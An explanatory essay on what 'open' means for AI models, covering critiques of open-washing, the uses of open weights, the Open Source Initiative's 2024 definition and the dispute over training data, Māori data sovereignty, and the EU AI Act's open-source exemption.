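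They separate three things that people expect from open AI. Transparency is the ability to inspect and check the code, documentation and data. Reusability means that others have the means and the legal permission to reuse the code or data. Extensibility is the ability to build on a finished model, for example by fine-tuning it for a particular job. Llama 2 offered a good deal of extensibility but very little transparency. GPT-Neo, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, offered all three, because its makers trained it on a public dataset and published the weights under a standard open source licence.

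But an organisation that wants to build a large model rather than adapt one needs several other things. The first is a development framework, a library of code for building and training models. Frameworks are usually open source, and the two main ones are PyTorch, which Meta created, and Google's TensorFlow. Meta moved PyTorch to a foundation but still helped to fund it in 2023, when three of the project's four lead contributors worked for Meta and the fourth had previously worked there. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that PyTorch had become the industry standard, and that this made it easier to fit outside developers' work into Meta's products. This isn't open-washing, because anyone can read and reuse the code, but Meta benefits from how many people do.

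Computing power is the scarcest resource. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia makes most of them, and developers usually program them with Nvidia's own software, which works only on Nvidia chips. Running a model for the public can cost more than training it. Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca that could run on a laptop, but they took down their public chatbot partly because it cost too much. Nonprofits mostly rent computing power from large companies or receive it as a gift. Widder and colleagues found a notable exception in BigScience, which trained its model on a supercomputer built for the French government.

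Data is easier to get, because collections such as Common Crawl are public, but making it usable takes a lot of work. BigScience, for example, combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand. Open data can also fail to benefit the people it comes from. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, restricts the use of its language data because it thinks companies with more resources would profit from open release and Māori would not.

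People also have to label data, rate answers and screen out abusive content. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya through an outsourcing firm to read disturbing text for low pay. Companies publish little about such work, and Widder and colleagues observe that hardly anyone criticises this as a lack of openness. The survey above supports their observation, since none of its 14 dimensions concerns pay or working conditions.

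Finished models are the easiest part to share, and sharing them can benefit the company that releases them. After Meta's first LLaMA leaked in 2023, so many people built on it that a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Fine-tuning is cheap, but whoever trained the original model has already made most of the important choices. Widder and colleagues compare fine-tuned products to barnacles on the hull of Big Tech.

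Their main historical parallel is Android, the phone operating system that Google bought in 2005 and released as open source two years later. Phone makers could use it freely, and developers wrote apps for it, which attracted more buyers and then more developers. Competition flourished among apps but not among operating systems, and in 2022 the British competition authority found that Google and Apple effectively had a duopoly. The European Commission fined Google billions for restricting competition. A company can thus give away one layer of a technology and strengthen its hold on the layers above and below.

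### Open to inspection, but not inspected

The paper also questions whether openness alone makes software safe. OpenSSL is open source software that encrypts web traffic, and two-thirds of the world's websites relied on it when researchers revealed the Heartbleed bug in 2014. The bug let attackers read passwords and other private information from a server's memory. Anyone could have found it in the public code, but nobody reported it for about two years. The project received around $2,000 a year in donations, which was not enough to pay for a proper audit. Afterwards, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others each gave $300,000.

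Widder and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI, because an auditor cannot tell from a model's code and data how it will behave in a hospital or a welfare office. That point is fair, but it supports funding audits rather than withholding what auditors need. Outsiders found serious problems in LAION-400M within months because they could inspect the dataset.

In the Nature version, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) make the central claim more firmly. They accept that the most open systems allow some oversight and experimentation, but conclude that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". They add that companies often talk about openness in ways that make this concentration worse.

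### What weights alone make possible

Weights are worth having even without the other components. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They count a model as open if its weights are widely available. The 25 authors include industry critics and employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

Research benefits most clearly from open weights. Some studies of how a model works internally are impossible through an API. Other studies, such as an experiment that simulated people's online behavior, including toxic remarks, need a model without its owner's safety filters. Companies also retire old models. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse mention that many research teams could no longer repeat their work after OpenAI withdrew the davinci models they had relied on. A scientist who keeps a copy of the weights avoids this problem,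 although *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* warns that an exact rerun may also depend on the software, settings and hardware.

Running models locally is also useful outside research. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to the developer. Other developers can adapt such a model to a language that large companies neglect. They can also change what it will and won't generate, a decision that Kapoor and colleagues do not want to leave to a handful of firms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so most of the world can only build on what others release.

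Critics who treat an open-weight model as no better than a closed one overlook these uses, none of which requires full disclosure. But Kapoor and colleagues concede much of the critics' case, including that releasing only the weights leaves questions about data, labour and energy unanswered. On market power, they expect more competition among companies that build applications but little change in the supply of chips and computing power, and they cite Widder and colleagues for this.

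In *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), Open Future, a European think tank within the open movement, agreed with the critics that openness alone would not democratise AI, but insisted that any alternative to Big Tech's AI would still have to be open. It wanted the European Union to pay for public computing power and for shared datasets with rules to protect contributors. After a discussion with the critics, Open Future still argued in *AI and the Commons* (2024) that openness can both challenge and enable the concentration of power. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, likewise call for public institutions to provide the computing power and oversight that open models lack.

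The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Widder and colleagues show that openness is not enough to spread power, but they also say it could still be necessary.

### Do Chinese models weaken the argument?

When "Open (For Business)" appeared in 2023, the best-known open-weight models came from Meta. Since then, Chinese developers have released many strong ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and reports that DeepSeek then narrowed the gap. The European index now lists DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Z.AI's GLM-5 and several others.

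These releases weaken part of the claim. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.AI out of Tsinghua University, so the American technology giants are not the only organisations that can train a very capable model. Customers also gain bargaining power, because several cloud companies can host the same published weights and compete on price. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* points out, in a discussion of medical uses, that people in countries that American companies block can still download a model. Even researchers use the term "open-source" loosely. The same paper calls DeepSeek's models "fully open-source", but the European index puts them around or below the middle, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 lower still.

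The point about computing power still holds. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list a less concentrated market among the benefits of open weights, a conclusion in which Z.AI, which co-wrote the document, has an obvious interest. But they also say that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, still saw a few private companies outside Europe controlling everything from computing power to finished applications, in a race between the United States and China.

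Developers still depend on a few suppliers, though some of those suppliers have changed. Many older entries in the European index are fine-tuned versions of Llama, whereas some newer ones, such as DeepCogito's Cogito and Yuan Shi Technology's XBai, build on DeepSeek or Qwen. The makers of these models can keep the weights they have, but they have no claim on the next version if the supplier stops publishing. Some of the Chinese suppliers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are themselves technology giants whose cloud businesses gain when more people run large models, much as Google gained from Android. Download counts are the usual evidence of these models' success, but they don't measure who earns money from them.

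## Must open source AI include its training data, and who decides?

Companies usually call a model open source because anyone can download its weights. The term has a stricter meaning for software. Programmers write a program as source code, which people can read, and convert it into machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly follow. Someone with only the machine code can use the program but cannot easily learn how it works or change it. Open source software therefore comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use the program for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it.

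The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American nonprofit, has maintained the definition of open source since 1998 and approves the licences that meet it. The definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, which rules out deliberately scrambled code. For ordinary software, it is rarely unclear which form that is.

The preferred form for modifying a trained model depends on the change a developer wants to make. The weights resemble machine code, and the training data and code that produced them resemble the source. But a developer who wants a model to answer tax questions usually fine-tunes the weights on new examples without looking at the original data. A developer who wants to remove private medical records from the model, or to find out whether its test questions were in the training data, needs the original data.

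### What the 2024 definition requires

On 28 October 2024, after two years of work, the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It keeps the four freedoms and requires developers to provide the complete code used to train and run the system, including the programs that filtered the data. They must also provide the weights, on terms that preserve the freedoms, and "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This account must cover all the data, even what the developer cannot share, and explain where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

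The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The data |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it for as long as it stays online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Anyone can get it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
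| Unshareable | The developer has an explainable reason not to pass it on, as with patient records | A detailed description |

The first row goes further than the definition, which requires developers to list the public data and where to obtain it, but not to provide a copy. The definition also doesn't specify how close to the original a "substantially equivalent" system must be, and the only sure way to find out whether a skilled person could build one is to pay for the training.

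Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Five passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible licences, or both. BigScience's BLOOM, the model behind BloomZ, would probably have passed under a different licence. It fell short because its makers forbid certain harmful uses, while the definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. The OSI calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models.

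### The case for leaving some data out

The OSI wants open source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where developers cannot lawfully share their data. A hospital could publish a diagnostic model with its code and a precise description of the patient records, and another hospital could train its own version on records with the same structure. Copyright can also prevent developers from sharing data. All Things Open, which publishes articles on open source, notes that European law lets developers copy protected works for training but not redistribute them. Even material in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another.

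The OSI argues that if the definition required all the data, open source developers could train only on open data, while their commercial rivals trained on everything else. It predicts that the resulting niche "would be tiny". It also denies that training data is a model's source code. It says the volunteers who analysed existing systems found the training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a model.

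The legal argument is sound within its limits, but the prediction about the niche is weaker. Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, lists several developers already training on open data, including the Allen Institute and the chipmaker AMD. Pleias, a French company, released over two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text two weeks after the definition came out. The more lenient rule has not produced a large niche either. None of the releases in Mozilla's 2026 survey came with a full account of its training data, which is roughly what "data information" means.

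### "The training data is the source code"

Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI and wrote the original open source definition for software, thinks it would also have worked for AI, with training data treated as source code. The security expert Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, takes the same view because data is how a neural network "gets programmed". The OSI replies that nobody programs such a model in the usual sense and that even its makers struggle to repeat a training run exactly.

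That reply shows that the analogy is imperfect but doesn't address the critics' practical complaint. Kühn, policy fellow at the free software charity Software Freedom Conservancy, objects in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024) that without the training sets the public cannot reproduce the scientific process that led to a model. A description of the data also cannot replace the data in an audit like those of LAION's datasets, because it can only include what the developer already knows is there.

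Kühn is less certain about the remedy. He suspects the ideal is to train only on public, freely licensed data, but he does not know whether anything less would be unacceptable, and he expects the best minds to need at least a decade to work it out. He wanted the OSI to publish recommendations instead of a definition, because once developers rely on version 1.0, it will be very hard to tighten.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, told Cassel that a machine-learning program is free only if all its training data is also free. It accepts that there may be good moral reasons to withhold medical records, and that using a non-free program to diagnose disease may be ethically excusable. On this view, the hospital may publish and use its model but may not call it free. The foundation thus separates whether a model should exist from what people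 should call it, two questions that the OSI's argument combines.

A contributor to the OSI's forum suggested a compromise in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*. The definition would require the dataset but accept data that anyone can access, even if its licence is not fully open. Distributors could then put models trained on data without a fully open licence in a separate section. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system made by volunteers, already separates free from non-free software this way. The proposal would not help the hospital, but it would end the dispute over models trained on the public web.

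### Did companies write the rules?

Schneier says the OSI "seems to have been co-opted by industry players" who want both secrecy and the open source label. Kühn says the OSI saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and that this gave more influence to those who would profit from having their systems declared open source. He adds that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was the "Thought Leader" for the consultation that began work on the definition. Sam Johnston, a Debian developer, told Cassel that the OSI's ten-person board had approved the text without a member vote, and that the drafters had ignored working groups that wanted to require open data.

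The OSI describes a much broader process. Slides published by the OSPO Alliance (2025) list workshops on five continents and online participants from more than 35 countries. Tracy Hinds, who chaired the OSI, told Gall (2024) in *The Open Source AI Definition* that the community elects the board that sets its priorities. Johnston and the OSI disagree about what the working groups wanted, and the number of countries represented does not show which of them is right.

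The OSI's definition does not look like the work of the largest companies. Models from Meta, Microsoft and xAI all failed to meet it, and the OSI's executive director accused Meta of polluting the term "open source". Two of the early critics, Tom Callaway and Julia Ferraioli, worked on open source at Amazon. Companies did benefit from the rule that lets them withhold data, but to use it they would have to publish their training code and describe all their data, which hardly any large company does.

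Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worry instead that a yes-or-no definition gives corporate lobbyists a "single pressure point", as they put it in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum. Their paper compares the situation to fair trade coffee, which began as a movement to help farmers but whose standards, they say, Starbucks and Nestlé later diluted. Their own survey grades each part of a model separately, but a law that grants an exemption needs a threshold, and lobbyists can press for a favourable weighting of the grades just as they can for a favourable definition.

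### When the community does not want to share

Most of these critics want more data made public. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, objects to that as well. It held a competition to collect recordings for teaching computers te reo, the Māori language. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). The speakers kept ownership of their recordings and trusted Te Hiku to act as guardian.

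New Zealand's schools once beat Māori children for speaking their language. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku, feared that companies would now use the recordings to sell the language back to Māori as a service. The broadcaster's article, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), quotes its data licence, which acknowledges the importance of open source technology but states that most indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from it. By simply open sourcing their data, the licence says, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Te Hiku grants access only to organisations that respect Māori values, stay within the speakers' consent and pass any benefits back to Māori. When the Pulitzer Center's article appeared, no outside organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether Te Hiku could enforce it.

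The OSI cites indigenous knowledge as one of its reasons for not requiring all training data. Its definition would still not satisfy Te Hiku, whose licence also covers tools made from the data. A model that meets the definition must be free for anyone to use for any purpose, including the companies Jones had in mind. Te Hiku's language project raised the same objection to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, which is among the more open models in the European index. The project asked, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, who had given OpenAI indigenous data and the right to "open source the derivation".

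A company that collected text from the web without asking cannot use this argument. Te Hiku withholds recordings on behalf of the people who made them, and those people know what it holds. If a company keeps its sources secret, the people whose work it used may never learn that there was anything to consent to. Te Hiku's case is an equally good reason to let communities refuse to share data and to make companies say whose data they took.

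### The definition after two years

At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla, endorsed the definition when it came out. Meta did not accept it. A spokesperson told The Verge that there was no single definition of open source AI and that earlier ones did not capture the complexity of current models.

Debian's position matters because the OSI based its software definition on Debian's guidelines. Johnston told Cassel in 2024 that Debian had already rejected the new definition, but only individual developers had done so. One of them, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that hidden training data would form a "data barrier" protecting a monopoly. In 2025 another developer, Mo Zhou, proposed a formal resolution against treating models without their training data as free software, but withdrew it before a vote. Kühn ran for the OSI's board that year, promising to seek repeal of the new definition. The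 OSI disqualified him because he would not sign its board member agreement without changes.

A year after the release, FOSS Force, a news site about free software, asked two early critics, Perens and Amanda Brock, who heads the British group OpenUK, whether they had changed their minds, and neither had. Perens said that most AI companies, especially Meta, did not accept the OSI as an authority, and that the definition had not ended the open-washing it was meant to reduce. In 2024 he had predicted many definitions, "maybe even one per company". Brock told FOSS Force about a report sponsored by Meta that included its own definition. She would define openness separately for software, data and weights, and OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" where it can.

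The Open Source Initiative had said it would adapt the definition as understanding improved, but in July 2026 its website still showed version 1.0. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* calls the definition an influential reference point but notes that there is no single agreed definition. Many users care less about the label. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers and found that members knew many "open" releases lacked data, code or a proper licence. Members valued the models because they were useful and under their own control. Open-washing had evidently not misled these users, but they are enthusiasts, and legislators may know less about what the releases lack.

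### What the label is worth in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives the term "open source" legal consequences. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse studied the draft of February 2024, which did not require detailed technical documentation for models under a free and open licence. They feared that companies would call models open to escape scrutiny. They also expected heavy lobbying over the "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content that developers would still have to publish.

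The final law kept the exemption almost unchanged, as the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. Companies that provide general-purpose models, which include large language models, now have the following duties.

| Duty | Closed model | Open source model | Open source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Excused | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | Excused | Yes |
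| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | Excused | Yes |
| A policy to comply with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

A model has systemic risk if it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid the strictest duties by publishing the weights of its largest models.

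The exemption is therefore narrower than Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared. The public also loses little from it, because providers of closed models give their technical documentation to regulators on request and need not publish it. But if an exempt model causes trouble, regulators may have no file on how its maker trained and tested it.

To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and how to use it, under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data or training code. A model can therefore fail the OSI's definition and still count as open source under the Act, so the argument over "data information" does not directly affect who gets the exemption.

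The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are stricter about money and licences. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a provider that monetises its model loses the exemption. A provider also loses it if its licence allows only research, or requires companies above a certain number of users to ask permission. Llama's licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The guidelines are more lenient on safety than the OSI. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a licence may reasonably restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, so terms like BLOOM's might be acceptable. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the law on them.

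The Commission published its template for the training summary the same month. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and list the most heavily used tenth of the web domains they collected from. Smaller companies may list fewer. This is much less than the OSI requires, and nobody could rebuild a model from the summary or search it for a particular photograph. But a newspaper could learn from it that a company had taken a lot of its text. Because the rule also covers closed models, it may do more for the critics on training data than any definition of open source.

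Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries for models already on the market by August 2025. As of December 2026, Meta does not yet have to publish one for Llama 3.
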